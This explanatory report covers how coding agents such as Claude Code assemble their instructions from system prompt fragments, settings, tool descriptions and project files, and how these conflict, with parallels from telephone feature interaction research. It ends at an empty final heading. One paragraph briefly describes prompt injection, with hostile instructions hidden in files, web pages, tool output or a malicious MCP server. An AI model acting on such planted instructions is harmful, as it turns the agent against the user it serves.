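# Conflicts among prompt fragments, settings and tool instructions in deployed AI agents

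## How an assistant's instructions are assembled

An AI assistant runs on a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Before the user's message, the model receives instructions from the company that runs the assistant. These cover what the assistant is for, how long its answers should be, and which actions need the user's permission. Software usually assembles the instructions at run time from pieces that different people wrote at different times, and settings determine which pieces are included. Pieces that work well alone may contradict or weaken one another when combined. The model still produces an answer, usually without mentioning the conflict. Telephone engineers call a similar problem the feature interaction problem. They have worked on it since the 1980s, when optional services such as call forwarding began to interfere with other services.

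Coding agents are assistants that read and change files and run commands on a programmer's computer. They are the best assistants for studying how instructions are assembled, because much of their source code is public.

### The pieces and their authors

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that assembles the instructions, runs the tools and manages the conversation history. All eleven coding agents whose source code it covers assemble a prompt in some way. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program of roughly 100 lines, fills in a single template. Claude Code, which Anthropic builds around its own Claude models, is far larger. *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), a catalogue that the software company Piebald extracts from each release, lists more than 500 separate strings for the version of 22 June 2026, including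 tool descriptions and helper agents' prompts as well as the main instructions.

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The product team behind the assistant normally writes it. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) explains that the harness has to send it with every request because the model retains nothing from one request to the next. Valente built a small agent for teaching, and its system prompt grew from 13 lines to 33, partly through repairs. For example, the model sometimes produced changes to files it had never read, so Valente added a line forbidding that.

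A fragment is any separately written piece of instruction text that the harness combines with others. A switch is a setting, flag or condition that determines whether the harness includes a fragment, or which version it includes. Users control some switches, such as preferred language, and a company's administrators control others. The product team can change some from its own servers. A few depend on the environment, such as whether the working folder belongs to a code repository.

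Much of the remaining text concerns tools, the actions a model can request, such as reading a file or running a command. Each tool has a tool description, which covers what the tool does and when to use it. The product team writes the descriptions of the built-in tools. Other tools come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Whoever made the server writes the descriptions of its tools and can add general instructions for using the server. A skill is a file of instructions, knowledge or a workflow for one kind of task, such as deploying a website. The model starts with a one-line description of each skill and gets the full text when a task needs it. Users, their teams and outside developers all write skills.

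A project instruction file gives an agent the rules for one code repository. The project's developers write it and usually name it AGENTS.md or, for Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's documentation also describes a personal instruction file for one user's preferences across all projects and a company-wide file that administrators install on every machine.

In Claude Code, the model writes its own saved memory, which consists of notes on corrections and preferences from earlier sessions. The harness loads the opening part of these notes into each new session. The model also writes the summary used in compaction, when the harness replaces a long conversation history with a shorter text to fit the model's input limit. Compaction changes which instructions are in force. According to Anthropic's guide to the context window, the main project file reloads afterwards, but rules that had loaded only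 because the model opened a certain file are replaced by the summary, along with the rest of the history.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows the same pattern. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes a harness that includes the user's input in a larger set of textual instructions. InfoQ (2026) divides that opening prompt into general rules, a list of tools, and an input section that includes AGENTS.md and details of the local environment.

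### One request through Claude Code

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a login bug. In Anthropic's walkthrough *Explore the context window*, which uses representative figures, such a message takes 45 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). About 7,850 tokens of text that the programmer doesn't see on screen have already loaded before it. The system prompt takes 4,200 of them, the project instruction file 1,800, saved memory 680, skill descriptions 450 and the user's personal file 320. Details of the computer and the names of MCP tools make up the rest.

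Outsiders could not easily tell how Claude Code built its system prompt until spring 2026, when an accidental leak exposed the source code. The leaked version draws on 28 pieces of text, eight of which go into every request: an introduction, general rules about the system, four pieces of guidance (on risky actions, tool use, tone and how much to write), details of the computer, and advice to note down important tool results before the harness clears them.

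The other twenty are conditional. Guidance on asking the user questions is included only if the question tool is available, the memory instructions only if memory is on, and the snapshot of recent changes only if there is a code repository. One optional fragment requires a second agent to check a larger piece of work independently before the model may report it as finished. Connected MCP servers contribute their own instructions, which the harness collects again at every turn. Any text the user passes on the command line goes at the end.

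Several fragments also exist in more than one version. The prompt for outside users had a short text on how much to write, with advice to go straight to the point. The prompt for Anthropic's employees instead had a text about writing for a person rather than a console, along with a rule against most code comments and a word limit that outside users' prompts lacked. The description of the computer also depends on whether the agent is working in an isolated copy of the repository.

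In a few places, the programmers had evidently considered what happens when two fragments appear together. One mode for running helper agents removes the older guidance on when to start them, because its own text replaces it. Turning on a "proactive" mode removes the separate instructions for a brief-reply mode, because the proactive text already contains them. Somebody had to notice each of these pairs and write the exclusion by hand.

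The system prompt is only part of what the model receives. The harness adds descriptions of about fifty built-in tools, each with its own conditions, then the project instruction files, the conversation so far and the text of any skill in use. It also attaches short notes to the user's messages, for example that the agent is still in planning mode or has open tasks on its list.

### The same request under different settings

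Two users outside Anthropic could send that leaked version the same sentence about the login bug, and the model could receive noticeably different instructions. In the comparison below, one user has changed nothing. The other has set the language to Japanese and written an output style (instructions on how the agent should respond) that asks for answers of fewer than three sentences.

| Fragment | Default settings | Custom output style, Japanese |
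|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The agent helps with software engineering tasks | The agent responds as the output style describes |
| Software engineering rules | Present | Absent, unless the style's settings keep them |
| Care with risky actions | Present | Present |
| Advice to be concise | Present | Present |
| Language | Absent | Explanations and comments in Japanese, technical terms unchanged |
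| Output style | Absent | Under three sentences unless the task requires more |

Two switches altered four fragments, and twenty optional pieces allow a very large number of combinations. The loss in the second row is easy to miss. The software engineering rules cover reading code before editing it, keeping changes small and not introducing security flaws. A user who only wanted shorter answers would have lost all of these rules by leaving one line out of the style's file. The fourth row matters to a user whose custom style asks for a long explanation of every change. The prompt would have contained both that request and the standing advice to be extra concise.

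### Changes since the leak

Anthropic has since rearranged much of this. In the leaked version, the system prompt included the output style and the details of the computer. According to Anthropic's current developer documentation, both are now in the conversation instead. The harness inserts the output style as a system reminder, which is a message added alongside the user's own. It inserts project instruction files the same way, though these were already outside the system prompt in the leaked version.

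The system prompt now comes in a long and a short version. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the text for its more advanced models. Anthropic's *Environment variables* lists a switch that selects the short version, with abbreviated tool descriptions, on any model. An experiment or a setting on Anthropic's servers can also turn it on, so a user may have the short prompt without having chosen it.

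The short prompt does not contain the software engineering rules, according to Anthropic's page on output styles, so the line in a custom style that keeps those rules has no effect. With the short prompt, the second row of the table would read "absent" in both columns.

When a change takes effect also varies more than it used to. A new output style now applies from the next message. If a developer adds system prompt text when resuming an old session, however, the model does not receive it by default until the session is next compacted, because Claude Code records the system prompt at the first request and reuses that record. Part of the reason is cost. According to Anthropic's page on prompt caching, the service can reuse its earlier processing only up to the first point where a request differs from the previous one. The harness therefore puts text that rarely changes at the front and adds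 newer instructions after it.

### One input and no check for agreement

All fragments reach the model as text in a single input. The harness tracks which file each fragment came from and which setting included it, but it joins them as strings of characters without checking whether the model can obey them all.

Anthropic's glossary gives a fixed order for Claude Code's ordinary settings, with company policy at the top and the user's general preferences at the bottom. If two layers give different values for a setting that takes only one, the program uses the value from the higher layer. By contrast, Claude Code concatenates instruction files, from the broadest scope to the most specific, and if two instructions contradict each other, the model "may pick one arbitrarily", according to Anthropic's documentation. Some cases have written rules for which of two instructions prevails, but those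 rules are also text that the model has to interpret.

Administrators can control some behaviour through settings instead of prompt text. If they deny a command there, the harness blocks it even if the model issues it. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight of their agents with versions from three months earlier and saw rules of behaviour moving from prompt text into such settings. Settings suit actions that a program can recognise, but are much less useful for controlling tone, length or the right amount of explanation.

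Anthropic now offers an audit in which the model checks a user's instruction files for contradictions. It runs at the user's request and by default covers project files, skills and output styles, but not Anthropic's own system prompt or the descriptions that MCP servers supply.

### Interactions, conflicts and attacks

An interaction occurs when the presence of one fragment or setting changes how another behaves. Many interactions are deliberate, such as the introduction that changes its wording once a user selects an output style. Others are side effects. By default, Claude Code reads a repository's AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md for the project, and a private file named CLAUDE.local.md counts as one. A programmer who adds this file to record one personal preference therefore stops the agent from reading the team's rules in AGENTS.md, even though the two files don't conflict. One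 setting reduces costs by moving the memory instructions from the system prompt into a user message. Anthropic warns that text there carries "marginally less weight", so the model may follow those instructions less consistently.

A conflict is a harmful interaction in which two instructions cannot both be followed, or one defeats the other's purpose. In an example from the same documentation, a developer instructs the agent to write commit messages, the short notes saved with each code change, in a set format with nothing after it. Claude Code's built-in instructions require a closing line that credits the model as co-author, so no commit message can satisfy both. The developer can remove the built-in instruction through a setting, but only if they know it exists.

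Prompt injection is an attack that uses the same channel. Someone hides hostile instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output, hoping that the model will act on them. In a conflict, by contrast, each instruction comes from someone with a legitimate role in directing the assistant. The two can be hard to tell apart, since a stranger may have written a repository's instruction file and an MCP server may turn out to be malicious. Claude Code asks the user to trust a folder before it loads some of the folder's contents. Injection is a security problem with its own literature and is outside the scope of this report. Defences against it would not help with the commit message, where the developer and Anthropic were both entitled to give their instructions.

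## Telephone features that worked alone and failed together

Telephone networks offer many parallels to the commit message that cannot satisfy both a developer and Anthropic. A telephone feature, such as call forwarding, voice mail or caller identification, is an optional function added to a base system, which here is the ordinary call between two people. Trouble usually arose when a subscriber ordered a second feature, or called somebody who had one, and the first feature no longer worked as described.

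### Optional services on computer-controlled exchanges

A telephone exchange connects one subscriber's line to another's. In older exchanges, logic circuits recorded which number belonged to which line. In the 1960s engineers began to build exchanges that kept this information in a database and handled calls with programs, so a company could add a service by adding code. The first public exchange of this kind was AT&T's 1ESS, from 1965, according to *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* (Reiff-Marganiec, 2002).

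The exchange kept a record for each subscriber. Only the telephone company could change the list of features the subscriber had ordered. Subscribers could change other parts of the record themselves, for example by turning on call forwarding and giving a number. These entries did the same job as the switches in a coding agent.

In *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, Zave (1999) writes such a system as B + F1 + F2 + F3, where B is the basic service, each F is a feature, and the plus sign stands for whatever operation combines them. An engineer can describe and test each feature separately, but how two features behave together also depends on the combining operation, which neither feature's description covers.

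For years designers dealt with this by hand. There were few features, and the company that built the exchange usually wrote them too. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), a Bell Labs paper, describes their method, which was to work out how each new feature should behave with each existing one. Its example is automatic callback, which waits for a busy line to become free and then connects the caller. A caller normally can't use it on someone who has call waiting, because call waiting lets a second call ring instead of returning a busy signal. They can use it if another caller is already waiting. The handwritten exclusions in Claude Code's leaked source look like products of the same method.

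The method quickly becomes laborious. In *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, Griffeth (1996) took eight common features, which make 28 pairs, and found specified interactions for 20 of them. Some pairs had more than one interaction, for a total of 37. Not all of these were faults, since a specification may also record how two features should work together, but someone had to settle each one. A hundred features would make 4,950 pairs, not counting groups of three.

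Zave, in *About Feature Interaction*, dates recognition of the problem to the early 1980s. It got its name in 1989, when Bowen, Dworack and colleagues at Bellcore published *The Feature Interaction Problem in Telecommunications Systems*. Bellcore was the research company shared by the regional telephone companies after the break-up of AT&T. Reiff-Marganiec credits the paper with introducing the notion. By then deregulation was making the old method harder to apply. Operators wanted to combine features from competing suppliers, who did not share their source code with one another, and operators sometimes first encountered a new feature when it was already running on the network.

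### Two features on one line

The simplest case involves only one subscriber. *Feature Interaction*, a review of the field by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), gives the example of call waiting and call forwarding on busy. Suppose Bob has ordered both, and Carol calls him while he is talking to Alice.

The exchange finds that Bob's line is in use. Without any features, it would send Carol a busy signal. With call waiting alone, Carol would hear ringing, and Bob would hear a special tone and could put Alice on hold to talk to Carol. With call forwarding alone, the exchange would send Carol's call to another number Bob had chosen, perhaps a colleague's.

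Both features respond to the same event, and the exchange can't do both with one call. If it forwards the call, Bob never hears the tone, and if it sounds the tone, the colleague's phone doesn't ring. Calder and colleagues conclude that Bob's expectations go unmet either way. A designer could try a compromise, such as sounding the tone first and forwarding the call if Bob ignores it. Bob might well want that, but neither feature's description includes it, so somebody has to decide on it.

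Neither feature has a programming error, so a tester who tried each one alone would pass both. Bob can at least cancel one of them, because both settings are his.

### Calls that pass through other people's settings

Alice has no such remedy in the second example from Calder and colleagues. She subscribes to originating call screening, which blocks calls from her line to any number on a list that includes Carol's. Bob forwards his calls to Carol when his line is busy.

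Alice's screening feature bars calls to Carol's number. When Alice dials Bob, whose number is not on her list, the feature lets the call proceed. Bob's line is busy, so his forwarding feature sends the call to Carol, and Alice is connected to her despite the screening. If the exchange blocked the call, Bob's forwarding would fail instead.

Alice can't see that Bob forwards his calls, and Bob can't see Alice's list. The two features also act at different stages of the call and possibly in different places in the network, which is why Calder and colleagues consider such cases very difficult to detect. *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions* (Au and Atlee, 1997) describes a variant that needs only one person, in which Alice forwards her own line to the barred number and then calls herself.

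In one example from Zave's guide, Bob forwards all his calls to Carol, who has turned on Do Not Disturb. When Alice calls Bob, Carol's phone rings anyway, because the exchange does not apply Do Not Disturb to forwarded calls. In another of Zave's examples, Carol blocks calls from Alice, but the forwarding feature replaces Alice's number with Bob's as the source of the call, so the call is not blocked.

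The same thing happens outside telephony. Bob emails Alice from the address anon@remailer because he doesn't want her to know who he is. The remailer, a forwarding service, passes her messages to his real address. Bob goes on holiday and turns on an automatic reply. Alice's next message reaches his real mailbox with her address as the sender, so the mail system replies to her directly from his real address, which reveals who he is. Both features did what Bob had set them up to do, and turning one off afterwards won't restore his anonymity.

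### The definition in logic

The review by Calder and colleagues gives a compact definition that many formal methods share. Suppose that feature F1 satisfies a property φ1 and feature F2 satisfies a property φ2. In symbols:

F1 ⊨ φ1 and F2 ⊨ φ2

Now combine the features, writing the combination as F1 ⊕ F2, and ask whether it satisfies both properties together:

F1 ⊕ F2 ⊨ φ1 ∧ φ2

The sign ∧ means "and". If the answer is no, there is an interaction.

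In the screening example, F1 is Alice's screening and F2 is Bob's forwarding. Their properties could read:

- φ1: Alice never has a connection to a number on her list.
- φ2: Whenever Bob's line is busy, anyone who calls Bob reaches Carol.

Each property holds when its feature is the only one present. With screening but no forwarding, Alice gets a busy signal from Bob's line. With forwarding but no screening, she reaches Carol, and nothing forbids it. But suppose the network has both features, Carol is on Alice's list, and Bob's line is busy. When Alice calls Bob, she must reach Carol to satisfy φ2 and must not reach her to satisfy φ1. One of the properties has to fail, however the exchange combines the features. The only way to resolve the conflict is to change a property, for instance by making an exception in φ2 for callers who have barred Carol's number.

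The formula also classes Do Not Disturb as an interaction, but this case is different because "Calls to Bob go to Carol's number" and "Carol's phone does not ring while Do Not Disturb is on" are compatible. The exchange could forward the call and then treat it like any other call to Carol, without ringing her phone. The properties can stay as they are, and the fix is to change how the exchange combines the features.

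The result also depends on how an engineer words the properties. If φ1 said only that Alice cannot dial a number on her list, the combined system would satisfy it, because she dialled Bob, and the engineer would miss the conflict. Au and Atlee's stricter property requires that every party Alice ends up connected to has passed the screening check. Carol's number never went through that check, so the combination violates the property. Calder and colleagues note that methods of this kind depend on the details of the properties.

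Some prompt instructions are easy to write as properties. "Nothing follows the commit message" and "a credit line follows the commit message" contradict each other as plainly as φ1 and φ2 do. "Be concise" is much harder to write as a property, because the formula can't give a definite result without an exact definition of when an answer is concise.

### Causes in the Bellcore benchmark

Researchers needed a common set of cases for comparing their methods. *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond* (Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues, 1993), from Bellcore, supplied one. IN stands for "intelligent network", a design meant to speed up the introduction of new features. The paper groups its examples by cause, because problems with the same cause may have the same solution. Its definition of feature interaction covers interference between two copies of one feature as well as between different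 features. For example, if Alice forwards her calls to Bob and Bob forwards his to Alice, a call to either of them loops.

Of the benchmark's 22 numbered examples, Au and Atlee count only five that involve a single user and a single network component. Ten involve several users, and four are clashes between customers' features and the network's own systems, such as billing. In the benchmark, the causes fall into three groups: violated assumptions, limits on network support, and problems of distributed systems.

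Telephone features can conflict when a new feature makes false an assumption about the network that an earlier one relied on. Bredereke's *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions* reproduces a benchmark example. A telephone company assigns call waiting to a number, but the exchange checks whether the line is busy. That made no difference while each number had its own line. Personal communication services then let two customers register their numbers at the same telephone. Suppose Alice has call waiting, Bob doesn't, and somebody calls Alice while Bob is talking on the shared telephone. The exchange must either sound the call-waiting tone, interrupting Bob with a feature he never ordered, or deny Alice a feature she did order.

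The order of events can also matter. Three-way calling requires the subscriber to put the first person on hold before adding another, but 911, the emergency service in North America, does not let callers put its operator on hold. Alice can call a friend in distress and then add the 911 operator, but if she calls 911 first, she can't add the friend.

**Limits on network support.** An ordinary telephone can send very few signals during a call. One is the flash, a brief press of the hook. Three-way calling uses it to start a call to a third person, and call waiting uses it to answer a new caller. Suppose Alice is talking to Bob and flashes to add somebody just as Carol's call arrives, before Alice has heard the tone. The exchange could correctly interpret the flash as a request to start a three-way call or to answer Carol.

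Credit-card calling has a similar clash over the # key. Many card services let a caller press # to place another call, while one voice mail service used # to begin logging in. A customer who calls voice mail by credit card and presses # too early may start a new call instead. Features can also fail together because one system lacks information from another. Some hotels used outside billing systems that could not detect whether a call had been answered and inferred this from elapsed time. Guests could be charged for calls that rang for a long time unanswered, but not for short calls that went through.

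**Problems of distributed systems.** Features on different machines act at the same time, without a common view of what is happening. Alice calls Bob, finds his line busy and turns on automatic callback. Bob hangs up and at the same moment uses automatic recall, which calls back the last person who tried to reach him. Both features try to connect the same two people, and each finds the other party's line busy. The same thing can happen if Alice and Bob both try again. Au and Atlee's software could not detect this case because their descriptions of the features left out exact timing.

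Features can also conflict when they share equipment. Call waiting and three-way calling both need a device called a bridge, and in Au and Atlee's example the exchange gives each line only one. A subscriber who has used it to answer a second call can't then start a three-way call.

Some causes on Zave's list have more to do with people than with equipment. One is that the parties to a call have conflicting goals and use their features to pursue them. In the benchmark, for example, one feature displays the caller's number and another lets the caller conceal it. Even a perfect network could not satisfy both parties when their goals conflict. Another cause is that the same condition can be handled in several ways, as with Bob's busy line.

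Zave considered whether the move to Internet telephony would solve the problem, and expected it to relieve only one of the eight causes on her list, the use of one signal for several purposes. Lennox and Schulzrinne, in *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony*, were somewhat more hopeful, because Internet telephones can state explicitly what they are requesting and there are enough addresses for each person to have their own. But they also expected new difficulties, because separate organisations would run the features, perhaps unaware of each other or in competition, and amateurs would write some of them. A user who connects outside MCP servers and skills to a coding agent faces much the same difficulties.

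An update can also create an interaction between products that had worked side by side for months. Thüm (2026), in *WIFI*, recounts that in 2012 he had carefully tested a baby-monitor app that could call another number, on a phone that also had Skype. Then Skype updated itself automatically, and the phone began to ask whether to make calls through Skype. This made the app of little use as a baby monitor, because someone had to answer the question on the screen before it could call a parent. Thüm asks where anyone should have documented this, and who was to blame.

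### Useful interactions

Zave objects that most of the literature treats every interaction as a fault. She defines an interaction as any way one feature modifies or influences another, and such effects are often the reason for having both features. For example, if Bob keeps a directory of nicknames for speed dialling, his telephone ought to display "Alice" instead of her number when she calls, so the directory should change what caller identification shows. Similarly, one feature can display a doctor's professional number when the doctor calls a patient from home, and another can track the doctor's whereabouts. Both are needed to send the patient's later return call to the right place.

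One of Zave's examples challenges the logical definition. Suppose a subscriber has several features for handling a busy line, each with a priority, and the exchange applies only the one with the highest priority. A lower-priority feature then does nothing, although its description says it should act. By the formula, its property has failed, so this counts as an interaction. She calls this result intentional and desirable, because the company can add a new feature for busy lines without rewriting the conditions of the older ones. If Bob had chosen to let call waiting override forwarding, his unforwarded calls would be what he had asked for.

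Part of this disagreement is over what "feature interaction" means. Cameron and colleagues reserve the term for interference with a feature's desired operation, so they would not count Bob's nicknames. Calder and colleagues grant that some interactions are benign, but regard them in general as capable of severe damage. But even the narrower definition depends heavily on what counts as "desired", as Zave's chain of forwarded calls shows.

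Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. Somebody calls Alice. Should the call go on to Carol?

If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, a call forwarded from Alice to Bob should go on to Carol's telephone, because Bob takes Alice's calls and that is where he is. Suppose instead that Bob is on holiday and Alice is borrowing his office. She forwards her calls there so that she can answer them, while Bob has forwarded his to Carol, his secretary. A call to Alice should now stop at Bob's telephone, because Carol should receive only calls made to Bob.

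Both situations have the same features, settings and incoming call. An engineer who inspected the two subscriber records could tell that the forwarding features interact, but not whether the result is right. That depends on why Alice forwarded her calls, and the exchange has no record of her reason.

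## How telephone engineers found and managed feature conflicts

An exchange has no information about why Alice forwarded her calls, but engineers could work out beforehand which features might be active in the same call and decide what should happen then. By the mid-1990s there were too many features to compare every pair by hand, as Bredereke (1996) observed in *Detection of feature Interactions in Intelligent Networks by Verification*. Researchers therefore tried to automate the work. Some methods checked feature descriptions before release, and others ran on the network and intervened during calls.

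### Filtering out unlikely pairs

Checking two features thoroughly takes a long time, and many pairs are unrelated. Filtering is a quick, rough comparison that discards pairs unlikely to conflict, so that people or slower programs can study the rest.

*Formal detection of feature interactions with logic programming and LOTOS* (Gorse, Logrippo and Sincennes, 2005) reports a trial of a filter on features from Mitel, a maker of telephone systems. For each feature, the engineer writes down the conditions that must hold beforehand, the event that triggers it, and its results. The engineer also lists facts that can't be true together, such as a line being busy and being idle.

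Suppose Bob forwards his calls to Carol when his line is busy. He also has incoming call screening, which refuses calls from numbers on a list, and Alice's number is on the list.

| | Forwarding on busy | Incoming call screening |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Bob's line is busy | Alice is on Bob's list |
| Trigger | Alice calls Bob | Alice calls Bob |
| Result | The call goes to Carol | Alice's call is refused |

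The program checks whether both sets of conditions can hold at once, whether the triggers match and whether the results differ. All three are true here, so it reports a suspected conflict. Other rules look for cases where the result of one feature triggers another feature. For instance, forwarding produces a new call, which may trigger more forwarding and start a loop.

For nine Mitel features, the filter reported 43 suspected conflicts. In 21 of them, both features responded to the same event, and in the other 22, one feature triggered the other. The program then generated test calls to run on a detailed specification of the system. Most suspected conflicts had two tests, one for each feature's result. The tests showed whether the specification allowed both results, leaving the outcome undetermined, or only one, which might not be the one the designers intended.

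Six of the nine features had detailed specifications, and the tests found no real conflicts among those six because Mitel's designers had already dealt with the suspected ones. For example, if Bob forwarded all his calls to one number and calls that came in while his line was busy to another, the specification sent every call to the first number. A designer might still want to warn Bob that his second setting would have no effect.

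A filter therefore gives designers a list of questions, many of which they may already have answered. It can also miss conflicts, because it works from short descriptions that leave out much of what each feature does. Gorse and colleagues compared only two features at a time, so they could not find conflicts that occur only when three features interact. Calder and colleagues conclude that many researchers accepted automated methods only as a guide to where people should look for conflicts.

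### Comparing properties and behaviour

Formal methods use more exact descriptions of the features. In some, the engineer writes only properties, which are logical statements of what each feature guarantees, and a program checks them for contradictions. In others, the engineer describes only behaviour, as a set of states and the events that lead from one to another. A program then combines the descriptions and checks for general signs of a problem, such as a state from which nothing further can happen or an event with two possible outcomes. A third group uses both kinds of description and checks whether each feature keeps all its properties when the features are combined.

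Calder and colleagues suggest that descriptions of behaviour alone may be better for finding unexpected conflicts, since nobody has to think of the right property beforehand. But these descriptions can miss a conflict that doesn't disrupt the network. When Bob's forwarding connects Alice to Carol despite Alice's screening, the call goes through normally and has only one outcome, so engineers can detect the conflict only if somebody has written down that Alice must never reach Carol.

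A model checker is a program that tests such a property in every state the model can reach. It begins with the initial state, computes where each possible event leads, and does the same for every new state until it finds no more. If the property fails in any state, the program prints the events that led there.

A very small model of Alice's screening and Bob's forwarding needs only three pieces of information:

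- Alice is idle, calling Bob, talking to Bob, hearing a tone after a failed call, or connected to Carol.
- Bob's line is free or busy.
- Bob's forwarding is on or off.

These make at most 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states. The property is that Alice is never connected to Carol. If the engineer leaves forwarding out of the model, Alice can only try to reach Carol by dialling her number, which the screening refuses, so the property holds. With forwarding included, the model checker finds this sequence:

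| Event | Alice | Bob's line | Forwarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Idle | Free | Off |
| Bob turns on forwarding to Carol | Idle | Free | On |
| Bob answers a call from Dave | Idle | Busy | On |
| Alice dials Bob, whose number passes the screening | Calling Bob | Busy | On |
| The exchange forwards the call | Connected to Carol | Busy | On |

The property fails in the last row. The engineer now has a series of events to reproduce on a real exchange.

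### Why the number of states explodes

A person can check twenty states by hand, but a realistic model must also include Carol's line, other callers and more features. Each independent part multiplies the number of possible states, so four telephones with ten states each have 10,000 combinations.

Au and Atlee counted transitions, the steps from one state to another, in models of three-way calling and call waiting. Three-way calling alone had about 200 and call waiting alone had about 1,000. When one person had three-way calling and the other had call waiting, the combined model had over 5,000. The number was so high because the features barely affected each other in this arrangement. Either person could use their feature at any point in the other's call, so the program had to follow every possible order of events.

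Engineers can leave out details to keep a model small, but this may hide a conflict, and too much detail can produce false alarms. Calder and colleagues found that only a few of the methods that used both properties and behaviour could search every state, and many examined only some.

Formal methods also have difficulty because features are meant to change the basic service. For example, a caller to a busy line normally hears a busy signal, but not if that line has call waiting. A program that reported every such change as a fault would flag most features. The researcher Robert Hall separated the background behaviour of the basic call from the foreground behaviour that a feature adds, which let him rule out many spurious conflicts.

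### Deciding during a call

A feature manager is a program in the network that watches a call and controls which features may act. Dave Marples and Evan Magill built one that assumes a conflict whenever more than one feature tries to handle the same event. Suppose Carol calls Bob while he is talking to Alice, and both his call waiting and his forwarding respond. The manager can undo a feature's response, so it explores the possible outcomes before using a simple order of precedence to choose one.

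This manager can detect a conflict without information about what call waiting or forwarding is for, because it only checks whether both responded. But it would probably not detect the conflict between Alice's screening and Bob's forwarding, because the screening acts when Alice dials and the forwarding acts later, when the exchange finds Bob's line busy.

Other researchers used software agents to negotiate between features. In a design by Nancy Griffeth and Hugo Velthuijsen, agents representing the features exchange proposals and counter-proposals until they find one that all of them accept. For instance, if Alice wants to hide her number and Carol wants to know who is calling, the agents might settle on showing Alice's name without the number. The agents can negotiate directly, or a separate negotiator can suggest solutions that worked before, which is the approach Griffeth and Velthuijsen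 concentrated on. In another design, each agent rates how desirable a goal is from 0 to 100 and adjusts the rating as the call proceeds. If there is a conflict, the goal with the highest rating prevails.

Many on-line methods resolved conflicts more crudely, by ending the call. Calder and colleagues ask whether this is so bad. A single call costs very little, whereas a complicated calculation slows the network and may still produce a result the callers don't expect.

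### What the methods must know in advance

Some feature managers used tables that listed which pairs of features could safely run together, so somebody had to fill in each new feature's relation to every existing one. Describing each feature separately takes much less work, because a new feature needs only one description. Simon Tsang and Magill avoided writing these descriptions by running each feature alone on an isolated network and recording its behaviour for the manager to use later. Their method also worked for old systems without adequate documentation.

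Negotiating agents don't need a table of features, but they do need a common way to express goals and information about which goals interfere with each other. They also need to communicate, and the telephone network gave features very little ability to do that. Marples and Magill's manager required the least, since it relied only on the messages passing through the network, but it also had the least information for making a good choice. Calder and colleagues found that the best resolutions came from methods that had information about the features in advance.

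A company could check its own features before release, but rival suppliers kept the details of theirs private. New features also appeared continually, so nobody could maintain a complete list. According to Calder and colleagues, this left only on-line methods that needed no detailed knowledge of the features, and these were the least able to choose a good outcome.

Standard message formats don't resolve feature conflicts. Two features may parse each other's messages correctly and still serve incompatible goals, so engineers would also need to specify what the messages mean and what each feature is meant to achieve.

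Calder and colleagues also ask who should resolve a conflict between features from several companies. They consider the service providers, the suppliers, the network operator and even the users, and leave the question open. The answer affects the technical design, because a network operator could build a feature manager into the network, while suppliers would have to build the necessary functions into their own features.

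### Chains of features in a fixed order

At AT&T, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave restricted how features could be combined, rather than searching for conflicts among features that could be combined in any way. They published their design, Distributed Feature Composition, in 1998.

Each feature is a "box", a program that can receive, place and end calls. When Alice calls Bob, a router builds a chain of boxes between their telephones, beginning with Alice's features and ending with Bob's. Each link in the chain is a small internal call. A box with nothing to do passes every signal along unchanged, so the other boxes work as if it were absent. An active box may block a signal, alter it or send a new one. If a forwarding box changes the destination from Bob to Carol, the router continues the chain with Carol's features.

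Engineers give the features an order of precedence, which the router uses to arrange the boxes. The order can change the result, as in an example from Zave that combines call waiting with mid-call move, which transfers a conversation to another telephone. Suppose Alice is talking to Bob on her desk telephone, with Carol on hold through call waiting, and wants to continue on her mobile.

With the move box next to her telephone, the chain is:

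desk telephone ↔ move ↔ call waiting ↔ Bob and Carol

The move box replaces the desk telephone with the mobile. Everything beyond it stays connected, so Alice can still switch between Bob and Carol.

Now put the call-waiting box next to the telephone. Bob's part of the chain becomes:

desk telephone ↔ call waiting ↔ move ↔ Bob

Carol has her own connection to the call-waiting box, which stays with the desk telephone, so the move box can transfer Bob to the mobile but not Carol. Zave gives two possible designs, in which the system either prevents Alice from moving the call while she has two people on the line, or moves Bob and drops Carol.

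Both chains contain the same two features. For Zave, the correct result is whichever one the designers want, so they have to choose it first and then coordinate the features to produce it.

The exchange also uses priority to choose among Zave's "busy treatments", the features for handling a busy line. Each treatment has a condition as well as a priority, and the exchange considers only those whose conditions hold.

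Suppose Bob gives call waiting the highest priority but allows it only for his family. Forwarding to Carol comes next and applies during office hours. Voice mail comes last and is always available. If his daughter calls at noon while he is on the telephone, he hears the call-waiting tone, and forwarding and voice mail do nothing. If a customer calls instead, the call goes to Carol at noon or to voice mail at nine in the evening.

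Giving one feature a fixed priority over another doesn't always fully resolve a conflict between them. *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking* (du Bousquet, 1999) describes a conflict between call forwarding and caller-number display. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the display, and Alice forwards her calls to Bob. When Carol calls Alice, Bob's telephone rings, but Carol's number appears only on Alice's. Giving forwarding priority removed the number from Alice's telephone, but Bob still could not see who was calling. Du Bousquet found more conflicts when neither feature had priority, because a feature with priority could completely hide what the other did.

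Some evidence suggests that Distributed Feature Composition worked outside the laboratory. Zave's web page *Distributed Feature Composition* refers to an evaluation made after 12 years of experience and the deployment of two major telecommunications systems. But the evaluation is her own, and success in systems built around the design doesn't show that rival suppliers would agree to follow it.

### Tests against known conflicts

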